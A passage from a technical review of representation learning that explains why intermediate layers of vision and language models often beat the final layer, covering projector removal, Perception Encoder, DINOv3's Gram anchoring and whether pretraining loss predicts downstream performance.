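Information about the task can only stay the same or shrink on the way to the output, but it can become easier for a linear probe to extract. Training makes the proxy's answer easy to extract at the last layer, but the loss doesn't require that layer to keep anything else. A probe for a task that agrees with the proxy should therefore improve all the way to the output. For other tasks, a probe should do best at an earlier layer, where the features are already easy to use and the network has not yet discarded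 them.

### Changing the task, then changing the proxy

Bordes and colleagues tested this on computer-drawn scenes in which they controlled the rotation of an object, the colour of the floor, and the position and colour of a lamp. They trained a network with labels to predict the rotation, then probed every layer for all of these attributes. The error was lowest at the last layer for rotation, but three to five layers earlier for the other attributes, such as the angle of the lamp. The network and the images were the same for every attribute, so the difference must come from the task.

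With SimCLR, the contrastive method, all the attributes were easiest to predict from layers before the projector. Rotation was easiest to predict from the encoder's last block, and the lamp's colour from the block before that. SimCLR recolours its training images, which may be why colour became harder to predict at an earlier layer than rotation did.

Stronger evidence comes from changing the proxy while keeping the downstream task fixed. Bordes and colleagues trained a version of SimCLR that treated any two images of the same ImageNet class as a matching pair, so that the proxy agreed with ImageNet classification. The projector's output then gave higher ImageNet accuracy than the encoder's. Another version used no class labels and instead paired images that an already trained encoder placed close together. This reduced the advantage of deleting the projector on several tasks.

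The researchers also trained a generative model to produce images from the representations at different layers. Given a photograph of a golden retriever, the images from the last projector layers of ordinary SimCLR no longer consistently showed that breed, but with class-based pairs the images from every layer did.

Sometimes, though, keeping part of the projector works better than deleting all of it. For ordinary SimCLR, the encoder's output was best for ImageNet with all the labels, but the first projector layer was better for classifying satellite images and for ImageNet with 1% of the labels. The 1% result fits the theorem of Dubois and colleagues that a representation needs fewer labels if it ignores the variation between views.

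### Is it just overfitting?

Overfitting to the training images is another possible reason the last layers do badly, but an experiment by Bordes and colleagues counts against it. They compared two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet labels, one with the usual regularization and one that overfitted badly. Accuracy on new ImageNet images differed considerably from layer to layer in the first network but hardly at all in the second, so overfitting had not harmed the last layers more than the others.

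They then trained a network on only 250 of the ImageNet classes. This network also overfitted, and its layers again performed about equally well on new images of those classes, with the projector slightly ahead. On classes absent from training, the layers' performance differed widely, and the best features came from the encoder's output or just above it. These results fit better with the last layers specialising in the 250 classes, a form of mismatch, than with them memorising training images. Memorisation should also have made the last layers worse than earlier ones on new images of the familiar classes.

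A change in the images can also move the best layer, even when the task stays the same. The researchers took a network trained on ImageNet labels, fitted probes to name ImageNet classes in ordinary photographs, and tested them on corrupted versions of the same kind of photograph. The first projector layer had an error of 58.0, against 59.0 for the last. The encoder's output did worst, at 63.3. Cutting the projector after its first layer therefore lowered the error by only one point.

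A projector also seems to protect the encoder from badly chosen training settings. When Bordes and colleagues varied the temperature in SimCLR or the learning rate in two other methods, ImageNet accuracy changed a lot at the projector but stayed almost constant at the encoder. Probing the projector is therefore a poor way to judge the encoder.

### Perception Encoder: 50 layers and several best ones

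Deleting the projector may not be enough, because the encoder's own last layers can also specialise. One example is Perception Encoder, a 50-layer vision model from Meta with 1.9 billion parameters, trained with a contrastive loss on images and videos paired with captions. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the frozen features of each layer on tasks that such encoders have a reputation for handling poorly.

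The table compares it with DINOv2 and with AIMv2, which learns partly by generating captions. Brackets show the best layer and the total number of layers. Higher is better for tracking and segmentation, and lower is better for depth error.

| Encoder | Tracking: best layer | Tracking: last layer | Segmentation: best layer | Segmentation: last layer | Depth error: best layer | Depth error: last layer |
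|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 56.8 (32/50) | 42.8 | 41.5 (44/50) | 38.6 | 0.249 (39/50) | 0.309 |
| AIMv2 | 54.7 (13/24) | 29.3 | 41.6 (20/24) | 31.9 | 0.311 (16/24) | 0.326 |
| DINOv2 | 58.5 (40/40) | 58.5 | 48.7 (37/40) | 48.4 | 0.279 (27/40) | 0.290 |
| Perception Encoder after spatial alignment | 61.5 (50/50) | 61.5 | 49.3 (49/50) | 48.9 | 0.262 (46/50) | 0.275 |

The original Perception Encoder learned from captions alone, yet its layer 39 features are better than DINOv2's for estimating depth, while its last-layer features are worse. DINOv2 loses little or nothing on spatial tasks such as this by its last layer, but its performance on questions about text in images peaks in the middle layers and then drops sharply. Bolya and colleagues found that the decline was generally milder when the task was closer to the pretraining method, as the mismatch explanation predicts.

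An experiment with a smaller version of the model tested which parts of the training recipe had produced the good intermediate features, using object detection as the task. Together, the recipe's changes to ordinary contrastive training raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points. The last layer stopped improving after the first change, increasing the image resolution in stages. Two other changes, a larger batch and a different optimizer with a higher learning rate, helped the network fit the contrastive loss and raised ImageNet accuracy, but did not improve detection even at the best layer.

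As the encoder grew, detection from the best layer kept improving up to the full-sized model, while detection from the last layer stagnated. An earlier study had concluded that contrastive encoders do not improve with size on such tasks, possibly because it missed the better features several layers before the output.

For tracking, Bolya and colleagues found a more specific cause. The encoder divides an image into patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each. Up to layer 32, each token draws mostly on its neighbours. From layer 33 onwards, every token draws on a few tokens in the background, which collect information about the whole image. The tracking test matches patches between frames by the similarity of their tokens, without training a head, so it cannot use that information and does worse when local detail is lost. Depth estimation and segmentation use a trained head, and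 their best layers come later.

Such global tokens occur in large vision transformers generally, but the architecture alone probably doesn't explain the weaker last layer, because DINOv2 is also a large vision transformer and it tracks best from its last layer. The contrastive loss compares one vector per image with one per caption, which favors gathering information about the whole image over keeping local detail.

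### Two ways to bring the features to the output

Because the best layer varied with the task, Bolya and colleagues trained two specialised versions whose last layers would be useful directly. For language tasks, they connected the encoder to a language model with 3 billion parameters and trained the pair on 70 million examples to predict the text that goes with an image or video. First they compared three layers at which to make the connection:

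| Layer connected | Average | Questions about documents and charts | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 76.9 | 65.5 | 112.8 |
| 47 | 78.1 | 65.9 | 115.7 |
| 50 (last) | 75.9 | 56.6 | 116.7 |

Layer 47 had the best average, so the last three layers were discarded. Almost all of its advantage over layer 50 came from documents and charts. The last layer was slightly better for captioning, as expected of an encoder trained to match images with captions.

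After this training, the new last layer was the best one for every kind of language task tested. One of these tasks, finding the object a phrase describes, was not among the training examples, so the encoder must already have had much of what that task requires. When the researchers connected both versions to a larger language model, the new version averaged 72.4 on documents and charts and the original averaged 60.8, even though they used the original's best layer.

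For spatial tasks, the encoder's last layer was trained to reproduce the encoder's own frozen features from layer 41. This worked for detection, depth and segmentation but not for tracking, which needs sharper boundaries between objects. A second target was added from SAM 2.1, a model that outlines objects, so that the encoder would also learn which patches belong together. On its own, the second target improved tracking but made the last layer worse at everything else. With both targets, the last layer beat the original encoder's best layer at tracking and segmentation. Its depth score was 0.275, still worse than the 0.249 from layer 39 of the original encoder without further training (lower is better).

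### Compression in language models

A language model has no projector to delete, but its last layers are still specialised for predicting the next word or a masked one. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested text representations from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying, clustering and comparing texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best layer after seeing the scores inflates these gains somewhat, but is unlikely to explain the larger ones.

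Skean and colleagues explain the result in terms of compression. The vectors for the words of a text may spread evenly over many directions or lie mostly along a few. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the share of the total spread that falls along direction *i*. The entropy of the shares is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

With four equal shares, *S* is log 4, or 1.39, and the effective number of directions, *e*<sup>S</sup>, is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, *S* is 0.17 and the effective number is about 1.2, so the vectors are much more compressed.

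In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word, the entropy of the representations drops in the middle layers. This drop grows during training and is larger in larger models. Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers filter out noise and keep the content useful for downstream tasks, whereas the final layers become too specialised for the pretraining objective. Within one Pythia model, several measures of the representations, including entropy, correlated strongly with task performance across layers.

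However, compression cannot be the whole explanation. BERT, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, has high entropy throughout its layers, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, compresses less than Pythia. Yet intermediate layers beat the last one in both. The more general account, that the last layers specialise in the proxy, fits all three models but is less specific about where the best layer should be.

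Skean and colleagues tested five vision transformers on ImageNet, and four improved up to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch in a fixed order, much as a language model predicts words. They conclude that this step-by-step prediction produces the peak in the middle layers.

But the other vision results also fit the mismatch explanation, at least in part. ViT learned to classify images from labels, so its pretraining resembled the test. For DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder, developers had already removed the layers nearest the loss (the projector and the decoder, respectively). This reasoning doesn't obviously cover the fourth model, BEiT, which learns by predicting hidden patches, as the masked autoencoder does.

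### No depth suits every model

If the best features often come before the output because the final layers specialise in the proxy task, then models trained to produce general-purpose representations should have their best features near the end. Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *LAYERSCOPE*. They froze seven video models, most of which also handle text, and tested every layer on recognising and clustering human actions.

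Six of the seven models had an intermediate layer that beat the last on at least one task, but the best depth varied widely. Gemma 4, which generates text, clustered videos best from layer 13, scoring 0.168 higher than at the last layer on a scale from 0 to 1. PE-AV Large, a contrastive model that matches video, audio and text, did best on one dataset at the first of its four video layers. The two models trained specifically as embedding models, which supply representations for other uses, did best at or just before the last layer.

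For finding the video that fits a written description, the five models with a shared space for text and video generally did best with final or near-final layers. Matching text to video is close to what these models learned to do, so this too fits the mismatch explanation. But the seven models differ in architecture, size and training data as well as objectives, so Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues treat the differences in which layers work best as descriptive.

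They also tried to choose a layer without labels. The best of their measures was RankMe, which estimates how many directions the representations of a whole dataset effectively use. On average, the layer chosen by RankMe was 1.43 percentage points worse than the best layer, while the last layer was 2.49 points worse. Choosing by a measure of how complex the data look around each point did worse than always taking the last layer, with a gap of 9.97 points when they chose the layer with the highest value and 4.47 when they chose the lowest.

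Better results tended to go with higher RankMe here, but with lower entropy in Pythia. The two measures are similar in form, but the entropy that dips in Pythia is computed over the words within a text, while RankMe is computed over a whole dataset. No single level of compression seems to be the right target for every model.

### Choosing several layers

A developer with labels for the new task can test every layer. But one layer may lack something that another has, so combining a few can work better. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) proposes LOES, a method that uses a fifth of the labelled training data to choose three or four layers, then joins their outputs.

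LOES first looks for a layer from which a linear model predicts the labels well. It then removes from every other layer whatever the chosen layer already accounts for, and checks how well the remainder predicts the errors that are left. The layer with the lowest score joins the selection, and the process repeats:

$$\text{score}=\text{error}+\alpha(1-\text{evenness})+\gamma\,\text{overlap}-\eta\,\text{class spread}$$

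Evenness is high when a layer's variance is spread equally over its directions. Overlap measures similarity to the layers already chosen. Class spread is high when the class averages lie far apart and not along one line. The constants α, γ and η set the weights.

Suppose the task is to name both colour and shape, and two late layers contain only colour while an earlier one contains only shape. Joining the two late layers supplies colour twice. Once LOES has chosen one of them, the other adds no new information, so LOES chooses the earlier layer next.

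The gains depended on how similar the new task was to pretraining. The table shows accuracy with frozen encoders and a linear head on either the last layer or three chosen layers. DeiT was trained on ImageNet labels, and the first two datasets use ImageNet classes.

| Encoder and layers | Mini-ImageNet | Dog breeds | Bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, last layer | 98.6 | 93.7 | 65.5 | 38.9 |
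| DeiT, three chosen layers | 98.4 | 93.5 | 76.2 | 58.0 |
| DINOv2, last layer | 93.7 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 48.6 |
| DINOv2, three chosen layers | 94.3 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 60.9 |

For DeiT, the extra layers did not help with classes it had been trained on, but they added 19 points on cars. Specialisation in the ImageNet labels would produce this pattern.

Using three layers also gives the head three times as many inputs, which could help by itself. But in a separate run with DINOv2, joining the last three layers raised accuracy on cars from 49.4% to only 50.1%, while the three layers chosen by LOES reached 60.1%. When Batra and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder and added a loss that kept its features from collapsing, the advantage of the LOES layers over the last layer shrank from about 11 points to 6 (82.7% against 76.8%).

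The exact choice of layers may matter less than using layers away from the end of the network. On a test of sorting requests to a digital assistant by topic, the last layer of ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, scored 78.1%, and its last four together scored 79.2%. Four layers picked at random scored 93.9%, close to the 94.5% for LOES.

Batra and colleagues suggest that training data also influences where useful features end up. LOES often chose early or middle layers in encoders trained on large, varied datasets, and later layers in encoders trained only on ImageNet. They infer that more varied data spreads useful information over more of the network. However, the encoders also had different objectives, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the objective.

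### A better head on the last layer

Choosing an earlier layer may be unnecessary if the last one still contains the information in a less convenient form. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) compares using the last layer of a frozen language model directly with its own method, Cayley-Encoder, which uses a small network to combine the outputs of all the layers. Across four language models and five classification tasks, Cayley-Encoder was on average 33 percentage points more accurate.

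Most of that gain was available from the last layer alone. A small nonlinear network trained on it came within about 8 points of Cayley-Encoder on average, and beat the best single layer in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. So for classification, the last layer appeared weak in large part because its information was hard to extract.

The result was different for judging how similar two sentences are in meaning, where the score depends on the angle between their vectors. The best single layer did better than the nonlinear network applied to the last layer on all eight similarity datasets, for all four models. On the dataset used to train that network, Pythia scored 53.5 with its best single layer, 25.5 with the network on its last layer, and 39.1 with the last layer alone.

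## DINOv3: image-level features improve while local features decay

Perception Encoder's features lost local detail between its middle and final layers, whereas the loss in DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, happened over the course of training. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a long run in which the features for whole images kept improving while the features for parts of images got worse, and an extra loss term that repaired them.

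### A student, a teacher and two main losses

The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.7 billion images, most of them from public Instagram posts. Like Perception Encoder, it computes a vector for each patch of an image. It also computes one for the whole image, called the class token. Image classification uses the class token, while dense tasks such as segmentation use the patch vectors.

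Training involves two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The loss changes only the student's weights, θ<sub>S</sub>. After each update, the teacher's weights, θ<sub>T</sub>, move slightly towards them:

$$\theta_T\leftarrow\mu\,\theta_T+(1-\mu)\,\theta_S$$

With μ = 0.994, a typical value, the teacher moves 0.6% of the way at each step.

The image-level loss comes from an earlier method called DINO. Both networks receive random crops of the same image, and a head on the class token turns each crop into probabilities over many thousands of categories, which have no names and emerge during training. If the teacher gives category *k* the probability *q*<sub>k</sub> for one crop, and the student gives it *p*<sub>k</sub> for another, the loss is

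$$L=-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$$

Suppose there are two categories and the teacher's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. If the student's are 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is 0.55, and an exact match lowers it to 0.33. As in other view-matching methods, this loss favours whatever the crops have in common.

The patch-level loss comes from iBOT and applies the same formula to individual patches. The student receives a crop with some patches hidden, the teacher receives the full crop, and the student is trained to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the hidden patches. DINOv3 adds the two losses with equal weight, plus a small term that spreads out the features of different images.

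### What happened after 200,000 iterations

Training runs usually lower the learning rate on a schedule that fixes the length of the run in advance. Siméoni and colleagues kept the rate constant so that they could train for as long as downstream performance improved. They ran a million iterations and tracked two linear probes. One predicted ImageNet classes from the class token. The other used the patch vectors to segment images from Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects. The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the area of their union, averaged over classes.

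ImageNet accuracy rose throughout the run, but segmentation began to decline after about 200,000 iterations and fell below its early level. A model with 1.1 billion parameters showed a milder version of the same pattern, and DINOv3 reports the problem in long runs of models above about 300 million parameters. The plan was to train for as long as downstream performance improved, which meant stopping after a fifth of the run if judged by the segmentation probe but continuing if judged by the ImageNet probe.

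This may explain why larger encoders of this kind had performed worse than expected on dense tasks. Web-DINO, an earlier model with 7 billion parameters, scored 42.7 on ADE20K segmentation, while the much smaller DINOv2 scored 49.5. However, the two models also learned from different data.

The decline extends beyond Meta's training recipe. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* reports it in all sixteen methods tested, with both frozen and fine-tuned encoders. To check for overfitting, the researchers trained and tested a DINO encoder on the same dataset. Its final segmentation score was still 4.0 points below its best, so a mismatch between the training and test images cannot be the cause.

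### Patches that resemble the whole image

Siméoni and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring the cosine similarity between one patch of an image and all the others. At 200,000 iterations, the similar patches formed a smooth, well-defined region. By 600,000, many unrelated patches were also similar to the chosen one. Over the same run, patch vectors became more similar to the class token, which represents the whole image. A patch of sky with such a vector may help to classify the image, but it is less useful for finding where the sky ends.

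DINOv3 concludes that the balance between the two losses is unstable and that image-level features come to dominate. A known fault of large vision transformers, in which a few patches develop unusually long vectors, does not explain the decline in local features. The model has extra tokens that prevent this fault, and its patch vectors stayed stable in length.

The evidence for the diagnosis is mainly that image-level features improved while local features decayed, which does not prove that the image-level loss caused the decay. The study of sixteen methods suggests several causes. In MoCo v3, a contrastive method, the patch features collapsed onto fewer directions, while in DINO the patches of different classes became harder to separate. The masked autoencoder also declined a little, although it has no image-level loss.

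The teacher may also contribute to the decay. Meta trained a family of smaller DINOv3 models with the same losses but used the finished large model as a fixed teacher. Their patch features did not decay, even in a model with about 800 million parameters, which is larger than the size at which the problem usually appears. A fixed teacher cannot change along with its student, so this result fits the idea that the two networks gradually lose local detail together. Another possible explanation is that a teacher with repaired features provides better targets.

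### Gram anchoring

The remedy uses an earlier checkpoint of the teacher, from before the patch features decayed, as an anchor. Let *X*<sub>S</sub> be a table with one row for each patch of an image, holding the student's vector for that patch scaled to length one. Let *X*<sub>G</sub> be the same table for the anchor. Multiplying such a table by its own transpose gives the Gram matrix, which lists the similarity of every patch to every other patch. The new loss is the squared difference between the two matrices, summed over all entries:

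$$L_{\text{Gram}}=\big\|X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\big\|_F^2$$

An image with two patches, A and B, shows why the loss compares similarities instead of the vectors themselves:

| | Patch A | Patch B | Similarity of A and B | Gram loss | Squared distance from the anchor's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Student, rotated | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0 | 4.00 |
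| Student, drifted | (1, 0) | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

In the second row, both vectors have turned by 90 degrees. The two patches are as easy to tell apart as before, and the Gram loss is zero. In the third row, patch B has become almost the same as patch A, and the Gram loss rises. A loss that held the vectors to their old values would penalise the harmless rotation ten times as much as the harmful drift. The Gram loss lets the student keep changing its features to improve on the image-level task, as long as the similarities between patches stay the same.

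Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after the full million iterations, when the patch features were badly degraded, and performance on dense tasks improved significantly within another 10,000 iterations. They replaced the anchor with the current teacher every 10,000 iterations. In the best version, the anchor processed images at twice the normal resolution, and they averaged its features down to the size of the student's feature map, which gave smoother similarities. The table compares different anchors, and lower depth error is better.

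| Anchor | Image resolution for the anchor | ImageNet | ADE20K segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 200,000 iterations | normal | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| 200,000 iterations | double | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| 100,000 iterations | double | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |
| 1,000,000 iterations | double | 88.1 | 54.9 | 0.290 |

Gram anchoring raised the segmentation score by 5.4 points and lowered the ImageNet score by 0.2 points, so the model could learn good image-level features without the decline in local features.

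Siméoni and colleagues describe the latest anchor as detrimental because its patch features had decayed. It was the worst of the three at double resolution, but training with it still scored 4.6 points higher than training with no anchor. It also beat the 200,000-iteration anchor at normal resolution on segmentation. Much of the repair therefore seems to come from the smoother high-resolution features and not from the anchor's age. The comparison does not include a late anchor at normal resolution, which would have separated the two effects.

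Gram anchoring may not be the best remedy for small models. *CODI* (2026) proposes an alternative based on distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. A small DINOv2 model scored 1.2 points higher on segmentation when fine-tuned with CODI's method than with Gram anchoring. Training with CODI's method from scratch increased the lead to 2.9 points.

### A second proxy, chosen with the help of labels

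The pretraining losses would not have revealed the fault. When Siméoni and colleagues added the Gram loss, the patch-level loss fell faster, but the image-level loss hardly changed. An encoder could therefore do about equally well on the image-level loss with good or bad patch features. It took a segmentation probe trained on labelled pictures to expose the difference, much as a linear classifier exposed the decline in Stuhr and Brauer's autoencoder. (Some language models also become harder to fine-tune when pretraining goes on for longer.)

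The Gram loss needs no labels, but it is a second proxy, and the researchers used knowledge of downstream tasks to design it. They chose an early checkpoint as the anchor because it did well on dense tasks. Without measuring that performance, they would have had no reason to prefer its patch similarities to those of later checkpoints.

A cheaper response is to keep an earlier checkpoint as the final encoder. In the study of sixteen methods, picking the checkpoint with the help of segmentation labels raised the score by 3.6 points on average over the last checkpoint, while picking it by training loss lowered the score by 1.0. The researchers also devised a measure that needs no labels. It sorts patch vectors into clusters and rewards three properties:

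$$\text{DSE}=\text{distance between clusters}-\text{spread within clusters}+\lambda\cdot\text{effective number of directions}$$

The constant λ puts the last term on the same scale as the others. Choosing by this measure gained 3.0 points on average, but the gains were very uneven. MoCo v3 went from 5.9 to 42.0 on Pascal VOC, and the average gain over the other fifteen methods was only 2.0. RankMe worked fairly well for choosing layers in video models, but its rank correlation with segmentation performance was −0.08, against 0.57 for the new measure.

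Unlike early stopping, Gram anchoring lets the class token keep improving. But it protects only the relations between patches within an image, and some local tasks depend on more than those relations.

### Appearance and matching respond differently

*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests two properties that a local feature might have. The first is appearance, measured by how well a linear model can recover a patch's colours, edges and textures from its vector. To measure the second, correspondence, the researchers cut out about a tenth of an image, enlarge it, and find the most similar patch in the full image for each patch of the crop. A match counts as correct if it lies inside the region the crop came from.

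Vision transformers of four sizes were trained on ImageNet, with the image-level loss alone and with the patch-level loss added. The table shows how adding the patch-level loss changed the results, in percentage points. As before, tracking depends on matching patches between video frames.

| Model size | Segmentation | Tracking | Patch matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +2.9 | −0.8 | −11.8 |
| Base | +2.3 | −6.3 | −16.9 |
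| Large | +7.7 | +0.2 | +3.3 |
| Huge | +9.1 | +0.4 | +4.0 |

The patch-level loss improved segmentation at every model size but made matching much worse in the two smaller models. Segmentation gives all patches of a building the same label, so an encoder can score well without distinguishing one window from another. In the two larger models, matching improved but all six measures of appearance fell at the last layer.

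These results complicate the view that the image-level loss erodes local features. In the smaller models, patch matching got worse late in training when training included the patch-level loss, and generally held steady or improved with the image-level loss alone. A patch-level loss does not necessarily preserve what is distinctive about each patch, because its targets are the teacher's learned categories, not the pixels. However, these models are far smaller than the largest DINOv3 and were trained on far fewer images, so their decline may be a different phenomenon.

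Weng and colleagues then applied Gram anchoring to the base and large models for the last 40 of 300 epochs, using an anchor either from the same run or from the run trained with only the image-level loss. In the base model, the same-run anchor raised patch matching from 24.8% to 30.1% and tracking from 55.5 to 57.6. The anchor from the image-level run raised them to 40.8% and 61.4. Recovery of appearance changed little.

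In the large model, the ordinary anchor improved segmentation but worsened tracking. The anchor from the image-level run improved tracking and all six measures of appearance, but worsened patch matching and, to some extent, segmentation. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

An anchor can pass on only the relations that its own features contain, which may be why the choice of anchor mattered so much. Weng and colleagues also point out that the Gram loss compares patches within one image, whereas matching requires similar vectors across two images. In the two-patch example, if the student's vectors stay at the anchor's values in one image and turn by 90 degrees in another, the Gram loss is zero for both images. But patch A is then (1, 0) in one image and (0, 1) in the other, so the similarity between its two vectors is zero. Only the other losses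 discourage such an extreme change.

### The same remedy on tissue slides

Pathology is a useful test for the method because its downstream tasks range from outlining cell nuclei to predicting which genes are active in a piece of tissue. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.1-billion-parameter encoder on 500 million image tiles from about 575,000 slides. They used the DINO and iBOT losses for 450,000 steps, then added Gram anchoring for another 20,000, with a checkpoint from step 200,000 as the anchor.

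| Test | Before anchoring | After anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to differences between hospitals | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| Average of ten classification and segmentation tasks | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Segmentation of nuclei, four organs | 0.644 | 0.657 |
| Segmentation of nuclei, colorectal tissue | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Prediction of gene activity | 0.414 | 0.404 |

The robustness index improved. It is high when the tiles most similar to a given tile share its tissue type and not merely its hospital. Segmentation improved on only one of the two tasks, although Gram anchoring should help segmentation most. Gene activity predictions became less accurate on average, with the largest drop for colon cancer, from 0.303 to 0.261.

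Li and colleagues kept the refined encoder for its robustness and patch features, and report its worse performance on gene activity as the tradeoff. It is unclear how much of either change comes from the Gram loss, because the last 20,000 steps also used a much lower learning rate and a more slowly changing teacher. The researchers did not run those steps without the Gram loss.

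## Language models: how far pretraining loss predicts later performance

DINOv3's pretraining losses poorly predicted the quality of its patch features. Developers of language models trust their pretraining loss much more, often with good reason. But the loss predicts later performance better in some comparisons than in others, and two models with the same loss can perform quite differently on later tasks.

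### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The standard pretraining loss, next-token cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

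Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, *e*<sup>L</sup>. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.16. A model that always split its probability evenly between three tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of exactly 3. Even a perfect model cannot reach a loss of zero on ordinary text, because several continuations are usually possible.

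The loss became the standard guide to progress partly because it is cheap. It needs only held-out text, without labels, and it changes smoothly even in small models and early in training, when scores on hard benchmarks may be no better than guessing. It also falls predictably as models grow. A widely used formula gives the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens as

$$L(N,D)=\varepsilon+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

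where ε is the part that no amount of scale removes, and researchers fit the other constants to smaller training runs. Finally, larger models with lower loss have usually done better on later tasks too.

However, averaging over tokens has the same drawback as averaging over pixels. Suppose a model reads a 1,000-token solution to a maths problem and gives a probability of 0.99 to every token except the one that states the answer, which gets 0.01. The perplexity is 1.015, which is nearly perfect, but the model would write a wrong answer 99 times out of 100. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that the model gets wrong despite its very low perplexity.

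### Equal loss, unequal results

Testing whether pretraining loss determines later performance requires models with equal losses. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, obtained such models by training on artificial text. Some of the text came from a random grammar, some from a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step, and some from OPT, an existing language model, restricted to 2,000 common tokens. Because they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their losses were close to it. The models predicted masked tokens, as BERT does, rather than the next token, but the loss is still a cross-entropy.

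In the first of three comparisons, training continued after the loss had levelled off. Accuracy on later tasks still rose, by 1.6 percentage points for a model trained on the grammar text and by 4.0 for one trained on the hidden-state text.

In the second, they changed the training algorithm. They gave one model an extra objective designed to spoil its later performance while leaving its pretraining loss alone. The table compares it with an ordinary model on two tasks, which ask for grammatical categories at different places in a sentence:

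| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A, accuracy | Task B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose representation consists of the correct probabilities for the hidden tokens. It has the lowest possible loss but the worst features of the three. Like the merging encoder for the coloured objects, it represents only the answer to the proxy task. This result is evidence against theories of language models that assume a linear head could solve later tasks from the correct probabilities.

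In the third comparison, larger models did better than smaller ones that had almost the same loss. The differences under a linear probe were 6.9 points for the grammar text, 4.5 for the hidden-state text and 2.0 for the text from OPT.

The second comparison shows what is possible at a given loss rather than what developers should expect, because nobody would train a real model with the spoiling objective. The other two comparisons are closer to ordinary practice. But all three concern models whose loss can barely improve further, which isn't true of current models trained on real text. While the loss is still falling, further reductions could easily affect later performance more than these differences do.

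### Flat and sharp solutions

If the loss does not distinguish these models, something else must. Liu and colleagues propose flatness, which describes how little the loss rises when the network's weights change slightly. At a minimum of the loss, small changes in either direction make it worse, and the second derivative for a weight θ<sub>i</sub> measures how quickly. Adding up these second derivatives gives a quantity called the trace of the Hessian:

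$$\mathrm{Tr}(H)=\sum_i\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta_i^2}$$

Small, independent random changes to every weight raise the loss, on average, in proportion to this trace. In the experiment on training algorithms, the trace was 8.01 for the ordinary model and 19.34 for the model trained with the spoiling objective, so the same changes would raise the second model's loss about 2.4 times as much. On a third grammar task, the flatter model scored 55.7% and the sharper one 50.2%.

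Training can favour flat solutions because each update uses only a small batch of text. Even at the minimum, no model predicts every token with certainty, so individual batches keep jittering the weights after the loss has levelled off. Liu and colleagues prove that, for plain stochastic gradient descent with a very small learning rate, this jitter gradually moves the weights towards flatter minima. The proof assumes that the minima form one smooth, connected set and that training starts from one of them. The experiments used a different optimizer, AdamW, but the trace still fell after the loss had converged.

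The same explanation applies to model size. A larger network can reproduce any smaller one, so its flattest solution must be at least as flat as the smaller network's. On the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as the models grew, while probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

It is harder to explain why flat solutions should have better features, and the proof covers only a very simple case. The "language" consists of brackets, with as many left ones as right ones in each sentence, and a one-layer transformer has to restore a hidden bracket. It can do so with two neurons that count how far one kind outnumbers the other. It can also use many random neurons whose outputs largely cancel, but this makes the loss more sensitive to individual weights. The counting solution is the flattest. If the later task is to compute this count for arbitrary strings of brackets, a new head trained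 on ten examples solves it perfectly with probability above 99.9%.

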